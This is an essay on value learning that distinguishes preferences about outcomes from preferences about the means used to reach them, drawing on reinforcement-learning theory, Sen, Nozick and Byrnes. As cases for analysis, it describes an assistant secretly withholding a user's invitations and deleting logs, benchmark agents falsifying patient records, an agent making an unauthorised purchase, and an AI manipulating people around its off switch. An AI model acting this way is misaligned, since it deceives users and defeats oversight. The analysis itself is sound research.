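# Preferences over Destinations and Preferences over Paths in Learning Human Values

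## Destinations, paths and the case where they conflict

People care about both where they end up and how they get there. Someone may want to live in another city but refuse a particular way of moving there. Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what people care about from their choices, judgements or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. It has to account for both kinds of preference, and a single plan can satisfy one while violating the other.

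Mara, an invented person, rates her present life 6 and a new life in another city 10. Her AI assistant could get her there in two ways. On the open route, it helps her plan and make the move, and she subtracts 3 points for the upheaval. On the covert route, it quietly lets her friendships lapse by not passing on some invitations and birthday reminders, until she wants to leave. She subtracts 8 points for that. Her final scores are 7 for the open route, 6 for staying and 2 for the covert route.

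Those are her judgements today. After she had moved, the penalty she assigns to the covert route would shrink to 1, the penalty for the open route would stay at 3, and the value she places on her old life would drop to 4.

| | Mara's total now | Mara's total after moving |
|---|---|---|
| Open route | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Staying | 6 | 4 |
| Covert route | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The units mean nothing outside the example, but the order matters. The covert route ranks last before she moves and first afterward. Whether her later judgment could excuse what the assistant did is a question about consent. In any case, the assistant has to choose when only the values in the first column exist.

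### The terms

A destination is the state of affairs at the end of a course of events, described without saying how it came about. Mara's destination is her life in the other city, which is assumed to rate 10 however she reaches it. A path is the whole course of events from the present to a destination, including what anyone does to people on the way. Each step from one state of affairs to the next is a transition. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) similarly gives a formal definition of a path as a sequence of transitions in which each one starts where the previous one ended.

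A path preference is a preference between two paths that lead to the same destination. Mara's preference for the open route over the covert one, 7 against 2, is a path preference, but her preference for the open route over staying is not, because those two options end at different destinations.

The idea is older than its use in AI. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. This fits Mara's case fairly well. She might think little of letting the same friendships lapse through her own neglect, but she objects partly because the assistant did it for her.

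In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the distinction between destinations and paths with two phrases. A plan that takes power away from people and returns it much later fits "humans will eventually wind up in control" but fits "humans will remain in control" badly, because the second phrase also covers the time in between.

### Four combinations

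A person can approve or reject a destination, and can approve or reject a path to it, which gives four cases.

| | Path approved | Path rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Destination approved | A couple wants the garage empty, and they clear it together one Saturday. | The couple wants the garage empty, and one of them clears it while the other is away, without asking. (The central case.) |
| Destination rejected | A club member votes against higher fees, loses, and accepts that the vote was fair. | The treasurer raises the fees without calling the vote that the club's rules require. |

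Mara's open route belongs in the top left and her covert route in the top right. She endorses the new life because she rates it 4 points above the old one, and she rejects the covert route because its total falls below that of staying put. She can dislike a route without rejecting it. For example, she would dislike a route that subtracted 3.5 points but still take it if no better one were available. She rejects any route that subtracts more than 4.

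Using a single number implies that any objection can be outweighed, so Mara would agree to the covert route if the destination were attractive enough. Some people would refuse however attractive the destination was, and a fixed prohibition describes them better than a penalty of 8.

The central case arises in ordinary use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' mistakes, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to compare three nearby hotels, and the agent books one. The benchmark's rules count this as a violation even if the booking goes through perfectly, because the user authorised only a comparison. The user may well have chosen the same hotel, but would still have reason to object to the agent booking it.

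### Impatience and opinions about means

Impatience can also look like a path preference from outside. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate gratification. People often plan to wait for the better of two options while both are far off, then switch to the quicker one as it gets close.

Suppose Mara lowers the value of the new life from 10 to 8 only because it is a year away. The open route now totals 5, so she stays at home. Someone watching might conclude that she disliked the route, when she only disliked the wait. The covert route also drops, from 2 to 0, so the gap between the routes is still 5 points. As long as both routes take equally long and their drawbacks come at the same time, impatience can change whether Mara goes but not which route she prefers.

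Opinions about which means work best are harder to separate out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the helpful response is to find her a healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell which explanation is right because it sees only her choice, which is the same in both cases.

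Mara's refusal of the covert route has the same ambiguity. Perhaps she expects it to fail, and thinks that a person cut off from her old friends would arrive in the new city lonely and out of practice at making new ones. That is an opinion about means, and good evidence could change it. One test is to tell her, hypothetically, that the covert route is certain to work and that the life at the end is just as good. If her objection goes away, it was an opinion about means. If she still puts the cost at 8, it is a path preference. Kanwal and Tran cite psychology research in which people keep a goal and readily swap one action for another to reach it, and a path preference limits that swapping. Real refusals probably mix the two, and a single refusal doesn't show how much of each is present.

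### States, rewards and returns

The technical work uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by assigning numbers to the results of its actions. A state is the situation at one moment, such as Mara at home among her friends or Mara settled in the new city. An action is something the system can do in a state, such as sending her a list of flats or holding back an invitation. A transition is the change from one state to the next that an action brings about. The reward is the number given to one transition, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a path.

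Mara's figures translate directly into rewards if each route is treated as two transitions, getting her ready to leave and settling her into the new life. On the open route the rewards are −3 and +10, for a return of 7. On the covert route they are −8 and +10, for a return of 2. Staying is a single transition with a reward of 6. Adding up rewards this way is a substantive assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such sums cannot easily express a wish like keeping a promise unless each state includes the relevant history.

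The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it relative to a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as the average return from starting in the state and following the policy. The textbook's formula also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Mara's numbers are not discounted. Her starting state therefore has a value of 7 if the assistant's policy is to take the open route, 2 if it is to take the covert route, and 6 if it is to leave her where she is.

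Just before Mara settles in, only the +10 lies ahead, so the value is 10 on either route. The −8 is no longer counted because it is in the past. Anyone who compared the two routes by the value of that late state would see no difference between them, although Mara sees a difference of 5 at the outset.

The assistant isn't given these numbers, so it has to estimate them, which is the task of value learning. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding form of this task, in which the system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour. This function scores how well things go by human standards. The system then maximises that score, aiming to do better for people than they could do for themselves.

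The best-known related method in practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will favour. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For Mara, the second step might mean showing her two draft plans for the move and recording which she prefers.

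Preference elicitation collects such judgements through questions and comparisons, and the results depend a good deal on what is being compared. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates preferences between states from preferences between trajectories, the technical term for paths. When Mara compares states, she rates the new life above the old, 10 to 6. When she compares trajectories, she ranks the open route first, staying second and the covert route last. Her ratings of the states don't reflect her objection to the covert route.

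### What goes wrong with half the answer

An assistant that had asked Mara only about destinations would know that she rates the new life 10 and the old one 6. If it knew of two routes to the new life, it would rate them equally and choose between them on any small advantage. The covert route plausibly has one, because Mara cannot back out of a plan she has never heard of. The assistant would take that route in a sincere attempt to serve the preference it recorded, and by her present judgement would leave her at 2, which is 4 points worse than if it had done nothing. A satisfaction survey a year later would not reveal the error, because by then she would rate the covert route 9.

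AI agents sometimes take forbidden paths to reach the targets they are given. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated workplace scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result just over the limit. One model called those results probable data-entry errors and overwrote all 25 records. The 12 models tested, which newer releases have since overtaken, violated constraints in 0 to 62.8% of runs, and most did so in at least 25%.

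Mara's assistant is only loosely comparable to these agents. Li and colleagues wrote the constraints into the agents' instructions, so the agents had the information about paths and overrode it, whereas Mara's assistant never asked for it. The falsified trial also failed to reach its real destination, since 25 of the invited patients were still ineligible. And one model had no violations in 80 runs, so pursuing a target does not make this behaviour inevitable. Still, if agents often violate constraints they have been given in writing, an assistant that never asks about constraints is unlikely to do better.

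Cases from actual use support the same conclusion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents and found 261 in which the system reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. These counts cover only incidents that reached the press or incident databases, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

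The opposite mistake is to treat every rejected path as a rejected destination. Mara hears of the covert plan and forbids it. Her assistant concludes that she does not want to move, drops the subject, and never offers the open route. She stays at 6 when she could have had 7. On these numbers this is the smaller error, because it leaves her 1 point worse off than the open route would, while the covert route leaves her 5 points worse off. A designer who had to choose between the two errors would have some reason to prefer this one.

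The same inference would apply well beyond Mara's move, because almost any destination has some path that the person who wants it would refuse. The journalist presumably also did not want anyone to commit burglary to get the eggs. A system that took this as evidence that the journalist did not want eggs, and reasoned this way in every case, would soon have nothing it was allowed to help with.

Direct evidence of this second failure is scarce, and incident records are unlikely to provide much. Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and news stories rarely cover help that an agent failed to give. The most relevant point in their study concerns control rather than inference. They write that practitioners often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and report back, and approving every step themselves. They argue that users need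 settings in between. Mara would need one that lets the assistant work towards the move but rules out doing so covertly.

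## Utility over whole histories

A utility function can score a whole path or only the state in which the path ends. If a path h ends in state sₙ, a last-state utility has the form U(h) = u(sₙ), so the final state alone determines the score. A history-based utility ("history" is another term for a path) can use any part of h, including the states in between, the actions and their order.

A last-state utility gives every path to the same state the same number, so it cannot describe a person with any path preference, such as Mara, who prefers the open route to the covert one. It is enough for a person with no path preferences, because all paths to a given state then have the same score, which u can assign to that state.

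### Rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards along a path, which sounds as though it must make the path matter. It need not. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over three steps, without discounting, the return is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels out. This happens on a path of any length, and mathematicians call it a telescoping sum.

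Altitude is an example. Suppose someone walks from a village at 200 metres to a mountain hut at 600 metres, either over a ridge at 500 metres or through a gorge at 100 metres. Let the potential of each place be its height in hundreds of metres, so that the reward for each leg is the height gained.

| Route | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Village, ridge, hut | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| Village, gorge, hut | −1 + 5 | 4 |
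| Village, ridge, gorge, hut | 3 − 4 + 5 | 4 |

Now suppose the leg from the gorge to the hut crosses a farmer's land without permission, and the walker subtracts 3 for it. The ridge route still totals 4, but the two routes through the gorge total 1. No choice of potentials could produce those totals, because all three routes start and end in the same places and would therefore have the same total. The reward must represent the objection to trespassing with a term that is not a difference of potentials.

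Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare these rewards to conservative forces in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its two ends. They include a discount factor γ, which turns the reward into γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the return into γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so the return also depends on the number of steps. With γ at 0.9 and no deduction for trespassing, the two short routes to the hut, by ridge and by gorge, still both total 2.86, while the longer one totals about 2.37. They also prove a converse. If all endless discounted paths from the same starting state have the same return, the reward must be a difference of potentials.

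Their work builds on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Developers often add rewards as hints to help a system learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that hints in the form of potential differences never change which policies are best in any environment, and that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee. On a path that stops, such hints can still favour one destination over another, because Φ(sₙ) stays in the total. But a designer who gives an assistant a bonus for each bit of progress, and takes it back when that progress is lost, has given the assistant no information about which ways of making progress are acceptable.

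A sum of rewards can capture an objection to a single step, because the walker's deduction is an ordinary reward on one transition. Objections to combinations of steps are harder to capture this way.

### Sen and Nozick on outcomes

Economists and philosophers reached the same distinction by thinking about people. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted on that chair, but would not rush over and take it. The guest ends up in the same chair either way but ranks the two cases differently, so no last-state utility can represent these preferences. Sen calls the final arrangement of guests and chairs the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes how the arrangement came about, including who chose it. The guest's preferences are consistent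 as a ranking of comprehensive outcomes.

*On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) uses the two kinds of outcome to clear up a dispute about Sen's own work. Sen judges how well off people are partly by what they are free to do and be, and scholars disagree about whether this approach is consequentialist, meaning that it judges things by their outcomes alone. The economist Kotaro Suzumura classed it as consequentialist in 2000 and as non-consequentialist in a later paper. Qizilbash finds that the answer depends on whether "outcome" includes the process, so a good part of the dispute is about words.

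Including the process in the evaluation can still change which option ranks higher. Qizilbash adapts a case of Sen's in which a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71, but discrimination against the woman would make both figures 74. The total is 148 years either way, so someone who cared about both the total and equality, but looked only at the life expectancies, would choose the world with discrimination.

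In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished end-state principles of justice from historical ones. Under an end-state principle, the justice of a distribution of goods depends on its pattern, such as how equal it is, while under a historical principle it depends on how people came to hold what they have. Nozick points out that everyone considers what a prisoner did before deciding whether the prisoner's small share is just. Under a historical principle, two societies with identical distributions can differ in justice if one distribution arose through free exchange and the other through theft.

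Sen counts the process as part of the outcome, so it can be weighed against everything else. Nozick holds that the justice of holdings depends entirely on their history, so a more attractive pattern of holdings does not make up for theft. Mara's penalty of 8 follows Sen's approach, while a flat refusal would follow Nozick's.

### Writing the past into the state

Sen's approach suggests answering those who insist on path preferences by including the past in the state. The final state "in the comfortable chair" becomes "in the comfortable chair, after the host insisted". Formally, this always works. If each new state is a pair of the old state and the path so far, the last state contains the whole history h, so a last-state utility u can return U(h) for any history-based utility U.

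No two different paths now end in the same state, so the test cannot be applied. Nobody could have a path preference under this test, whatever they said or did. A critic can conclude from this that the distinction was always empty, and that whether Mara objects to a path or to a destination depends on how someone describes the states.

The critic is right that the distinction depends on how the states are described, but it still matters. Once a questionnaire or a learning system has a fixed set of states, those states either capture what a person cares about or they don't, and the designer needs to know which. If the states record only which city Mara lives in, they leave out her objection, even if a longer description would have included it.

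Worse, unlimited redescription can make any behaviour look sensible. In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap it back, and keeps going. He is wasting his money if he cares about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he is paying for the fun of making the waiter run to and from the kitchen. Byrnes also cites Rohin Shah's observation that any behaviour is optimal for some utility over histories. A value learner with complete freedom to choose such utilities could explain all of a person's past choices without being able to predict any future ones.

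John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses this problem using the example of a man called Maurice. He chooses Rome over mountaineering because climbing frightens him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over home because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, but Maurice can escape the charge of inconsistency by saying that staying at home after turning down a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. But if people may always split outcomes like this, nobody's preferences can ever be inconsistent.

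Broome answers that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes only if cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other. By the same standard, arriving in a new city after someone secretly cut off your friends is a different outcome from arriving after saying goodbye to them, but it doesn't matter whether you arrive after an even or odd number of emails.

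The rule requires someone to judge which preferences are rational, so anyone who thinks that no preference is irrational in itself can't use it. An AI system that applied it would be assessing people's reasons as well as recording their choices. But a learning system has to make some version of this judgment anyway, because it sees a limited number of choices and can't learn from them unless it treats most facts about the past as irrelevant.

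### Byrnes and the logbook

Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. A preference over future states depends only on the state of the world after a course of action has finished, and typically long after. Other preferences may depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He doubts that an AI system with preferences purely about future states can be corrigible, which means letting people switch it off or correct it. His rough proposal is to score each plan both for its result (his example is a large number of paperclips) and for whether humans remain in control throughout.

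Several readers objected. One asked Byrnes to imagine a world with a logbook that records every event as it happens, so that a preference about the path becomes a preference about what the book contains in the far future. Byrnes replied that the AI will tamper with the book if it can. If it can't, he thinks it clearer to say that the AI has preferences over histories and that the book is a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences.

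Writing the past into the state has a practical weakness. A modeller can stipulate that the state contains the true history, but in the world it contains only records, and a system scored on records can raise its score by altering them. An assistant that took Mara's covert route could delete the message log afterwards. The reader who proposed the logbook argued that there are too many records in the world for anyone to falsify them all consistently and in secret. That is probably true, but the assistant would need to falsify only the records that someone was going to check.

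Byrnes also accepts that, because the laws of motion run backwards as well as forwards, a complete description of the world at one moment fixes everything that came before it. Any ranking of histories is therefore equivalent to some ranking of final states. He regards this as a technicality, because a simple preference for telling the truth now would turn into a preference, too complicated for anyone to write down, about the positions of atoms at some later date.

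The same reader also objected that what counts as a destination depends on the timescale, which is harder to answer. To someone planning a school day, each lesson is a single state, and a pupil may care how the breaks are spaced. To someone thinking about what a history course covers, a day is too short to matter and the states are periods such as the Iron Age. Living in the new city is the destination of Mara's move, but it is also part of the path to wherever she will be at sixty. Any question about destinations must therefore specify a date, and the choice of date can change the answer.

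Another reader pointed out that earlier formal papers on corrigibility had already defined rewards or utilities over histories. Byrnes conceded that he had not read one of these papers. His contrast still holds, but it is a weaker criticism of past research than his post first suggested.

### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Whether they can express a preference about a combination of steps depends on what the state records.

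Suppose someone has an offer of a job in another city. She would be happy to change both her job and her city, or to change neither. Either half-change would leave her with a miserable commute. An assistant settles the job first and the city afterwards, and its state at the second decision is just "choosing a city", with no record of the job. Let a be the reward for changing the job and b for keeping it, and let c be the reward for moving and d for staying. The four returns are:

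| | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Change job | a + c | a + d |
| Keep job | b + c | b + d |

She ranks changing both above changing only the job, so a + c > a + d, and therefore c > d. She ranks changing neither above changing only the city, so b + d > b + c, and therefore d > c. These inequalities contradict each other, so no additive reward gives her ranking. Discounting doesn't remove the contradiction, because it multiplies c and d by the same positive number.

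Those four results are different lives, so this is not yet a path preference. But the same arithmetic applies when the destination is fixed. Suppose a family will sell the parents' house whatever happens, and the eldest son has to decide whether to consult each of his two sisters. Consulting both is fine, and consulting neither at least treats them alike, but consulting only one is an insult. If the state at the second decision leaves out whether he consulted the first sister, no Markov reward can express this preference.

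Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved more generally that a Markov reward cannot always capture what a designer wants to convey, whether that is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. Their trajectory example reverses the one about the job and the city. An agent chooses twice between the same two options, and the good trajectories are those in which its two choices differ. Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four constant policies better than all the others.

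They also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For trajectories, it turns each comparison into an inequality between sums of rewards, as in the example above, and checks whether all the inequalities can be satisfied at once. To see how common the problem is, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 at a time. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so this does not show how often human preferences have no suitable reward.

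*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that these results concern rewards that are Markov in the environment's original states. It also discusses one of the counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. That case has little bearing on ordinary preferences. The example with two decisions is more serious because the agent faces both decisions.

The obvious remedy is to record the first decision, so that the reward for moving can be high after a change of job and low otherwise. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could depend on history, but they doubt that rewards over whole histories are reasonable to learn, because the number of histories grows so fast. Twenty yes-or-no decisions give 1,048,576 possible histories.

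A related limit applies to flat prohibitions. If breaking a rule carries a penalty of 1,000, a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it loses only 1 point on average, and any larger benefit outweighs that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study objectives with strict priorities, where a second reward matters only between policies that tie on the first. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks all policies as such an objective does. This result concerns the whole ranking. If only the best policy matters, and it always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward will make it optimal. Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of imperfect policies matters too, because training rarely finds the best one.

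### What could have happened

Some objections are to what an assistant would have done in a situation that never arose. Suppose an assistant asks a user for permission, the user agrees, and the plan goes ahead. In one version, the assistant would have stopped if the user had refused, and in the other it would have carried on anyway. The two paths contain the same events, so even a history-based utility gives them the same score, unless the path also describes how the assistant was disposed to act.

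One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that whether an AI can be turned off depends on what would happen if someone tried, which a path on which nobody tries doesn't reveal. The reader also warned that an AI that merely prefers histories in which pressing the switch and shutting down go together has a reason to manipulate people into pressing or not pressing it. Byrnes suggested scoring histories from an all-seeing point of view that includes what the AI is trying to do. The reader replied that the AI would then have to optimise over descriptions of its own reasoning, which leads to problems of self-reference.

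Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal tasks, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which specifies where each action can lead. For instance, the agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start.

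Skalse and Abate prove that in any single known environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way a modal reward does. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward never depended on what was possible. To write the ordinary version, a designer would need to know the environment in enough detail beforehand to list every state from which return is possible. A reward for keeping refusal possible would need a similar list of the situations in which a "no" would take effect, and the list would go out of date whenever the assistant gained a new tool. They also point out that most reward-learning methods fit a single Markov reward to their data, so they assume the wrong kind of model for tasks like these.

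### Rewards with a memory

When a preference depends on what has already happened, the system may need to track only a small part of the past. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks that part. It has a finite set of nodes, rules for moving between nodes when certain events occur, and rewards for those moves. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that the nodes summarise the task's history, so a reward that is not Markov in the original states becomes Markov in pairs of state and node.

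The job and city example needs one node for "changed job" and another for "kept job". At "changed job", moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. At "kept job", staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. Changing both or neither therefore totals 1, and changing only one totals 0. The saving is larger when there are more decisions. If the eldest son had 20 relatives to consult and the rule was still all or none, four nodes would be enough: no decisions yet, everyone consulted so far, no one consulted so far, and a mixture. They would replace more than a million possible pasts.

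*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can produce some rankings of policies that Markov rewards cannot. But reward machines cannot capture the possibility of refusal, because they change state only in response to events that actually occur.

Early work on reward machines assumed that a person would supply the machine. Later methods learn it, but *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes several of them as fragile when rewards are noisy. This is a serious weakness for value learning because people's ratings are rarely consistent.

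*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) learns a history-dependent reward from comparisons between trajectories made by an automaton, without human input. In one task, an agent on a small grid has to get a key, open a chest for a sword and pick up a shield before it can defeat a dragon. The automaton ranks trajectories by how many of these subgoals they completed in the right order, and distance to the next subgoal counts for less. The method then fits a reward to these comparisons as a function of the agent's state and the automaton's node. In six simulated environments, it learned effective policies and often did better than handwritten rewards.

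The learned policy is also provably close to the best one under certain assumptions, including that the learned return is close to the true return on most trajectories. This is a strong assumption, because comparisons reveal the order of trajectories but not the size of the gaps between them. A more basic difficulty for value learning is that the automaton already specifies which facts about the past matter, so someone had to know this before learning began.

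Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove that requirement. Their method uses only the states an agent passes through and how it acts. If the agent behaves differently in the same state after two different pasts, those pasts must lead to different nodes. The method collects many such pairs and searches for a machine consistent with all of them. In one test, a simulated robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. The method recovered both the machine and the grouping of cells into rooms, apart from the names, using pasts of up to nine steps and about 414 million pairs. A version that chose which pasts to ask about needed about 292,000 pairs, and with its larger setting it found the right answer in 96.6% of trials.

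The method assumes a small set of distinct states and access to the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally, so it is far from usable for learning about people. It also detects that an agent distinguishes between two pasts only if the agent acts differently after them. Mara could object strongly to the covert route for years without her behaviour revealing it, because she has never been in a position to discover such a route.

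## Reasons for rejecting a path to a destination one endorses

People may reject every path to a destination they want, and their reasons can differ. Daniel, another invented person, would like to live near his daughter in Lisbon but has refused each plan she has offered. He might find the move too much effort, fear getting stuck there, think something in the plan is morally wrong, be unwilling to go without his brother, or favour whatever he already has. His daughter can try to tell these reasons apart by changing one feature of the plan and asking him again.

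| Reason | Change to the plan | Sign that this was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Costs borne on the way | A removal firm does all the work for free. | He agrees to go. |
| Risk of being stranded | His old flat stays empty for two years in case he wants it back. | He agrees to go. |
| Objection to the means | His daughter had planned to lie on his residence application. They now apply honestly, with the same effort and the same odds. | He agrees to go. |
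| Unwillingness to go alone | His brother moves too. | He agrees to go. |
| Bias toward the present state | He imagines that he already lives in Lisbon and that someone offers to move him back. | He refuses that move as well, and costs, risks, means and company don't explain it. |

Daniel may have several reasons at once, and a change that addresses only one of them will not persuade him. Some changes address more than one, as when keeping the old flat reduces the risk of being stranded and also spares him the work of selling it.

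Objections to the means are especially hard to isolate, because bad means usually cause other harms too. Mara subtracts 8 points for the covert route, on which her assistant holds back invitations until her friendships lapse. A phone fault could have lost the same invitations by accident. If she would subtract 2 points for that, the other 6 are for what the assistant did. If she would subtract all 8, she objects to losing her friends, and the deception doesn't add to her objection.

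Only the last of the five reasons is a mistake by definition. Daniel could be wrong about how hard the move would be or how easily he could return, but caring about those things is not a mistake.

### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the first group's service. Some customers may have adapted to their service, for instance by buying a generator, but Bostrom and Ord point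 out that other experiments have ruled out many explanations of this kind.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to someone who thinks that changing a quantity, such as average human intelligence, in one direction would make things worse overall. If they think a change in the opposite direction would also make things worse, they imply that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that any small change from it would be for the worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. The person should therefore explain why it is. If they don't, Bostrom and Ord see reason to suspect bias.

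Someone can endorse a destination but reject the path to it because of transition costs. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present heights. Someone can therefore oppose a change in either direction without believing that the present level is best. Risk can also be a reason, if the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains.

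Transition costs can keep an unbiased person where she is, whichever place she starts from. Suppose she rates life in one city 6 a year and life in another 8 a year, and moving either way has a one-time cost of 3. Over a single year, she should stay in the first city, because staying gives 6 and moving gives 8 − 3 = 5. If she started in the second city, she should stay there too, because staying gives 8 and moving gives 6 − 3 = 3. Over two years, she should move from the first city to the second, because moving gives 16 − 3 = 13 and staying gives 12. Bostrom and Ord make the same point about human enhancement, where the costs of adjusting come once and the benefits last. They add that people have to weigh the two by intuition, which status quo bias can also distort.

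Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to deal with this. In their story, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident unless they do something to prevent it. It would be absurd to prevent it by, for example, pouring more poison into the water. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people should accept higher intelligence here, there is a strong prima facie case for taking the therapy even if nobody had poisoned the water.

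They say that the answer to the second question already takes transition costs into account. This is true in their story because most of those costs still lie ahead, since schools and tax codes need changing only when intelligence rises above its old level. It would not be true of Daniel if a flood had already driven him to Lisbon. He would already have done the packing, so his wish to stay would not show that the move had been worth making.

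Neither test can show that an objection to a path is a mistake. The simple test adds little in Daniel's case, since he already agrees that Lisbon would be better than where he is. The double test is more relevant because it involves two paths to the same destination, one direct and one by way of an accident. Someone who accepts the second and rejects the first may be biased or may have a path preference. Suppose a phone fault had made Mara miss her invitations, she had moved, and somebody offered to move her back. She might well decline because she likes her new life, but that wouldn't show that her assistant would have been right to cut her off from her friends on purpose.

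Bostrom and Ord might not disagree. They limit their argument to consequences, and in a footnote they mostly set aside the view that the value of a state depends on how it came about. They also concede that their two scenarios may differ in other morally relevant ways, such as acting versus allowing. Clarke (2016) argues that, even within the limits they set, the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise and that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet its burden of proof.

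### Reversing the experience machine

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which introduced the distinction between end-state and historical principles, also describes a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers concluded that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure. If so, those who refuse are rejecting the destination. But if people who refuse to enter the machine would also refuse to leave it, their refusal depends partly on where they start.

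De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by telling students that their lives so far had been a simulation and asking whether they wanted to unplug. He gave groups of about 24 students different descriptions of life outside. When he gave no description, 54% chose to return to reality, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Half chose to return when told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when told they would be in a maximum-security prison. In another version, he said that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay in the simulation. De Brigard attributed the pattern to status quo bias and concluded that people's reluctance to plug in is not evidence that they value reality.

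The samples were small. Adding the sentence about an unfamiliar life raised the share who stayed by 13 percentage points, or about three people in a group of 24. De Brigard also never gave Nozick's original question to his own students, so there is no direct comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that the share choosing reality falls to 13% when people imagine that they are already plugged in. That figure comes from the prison version, where people could have reason to prefer the machine even without bias.

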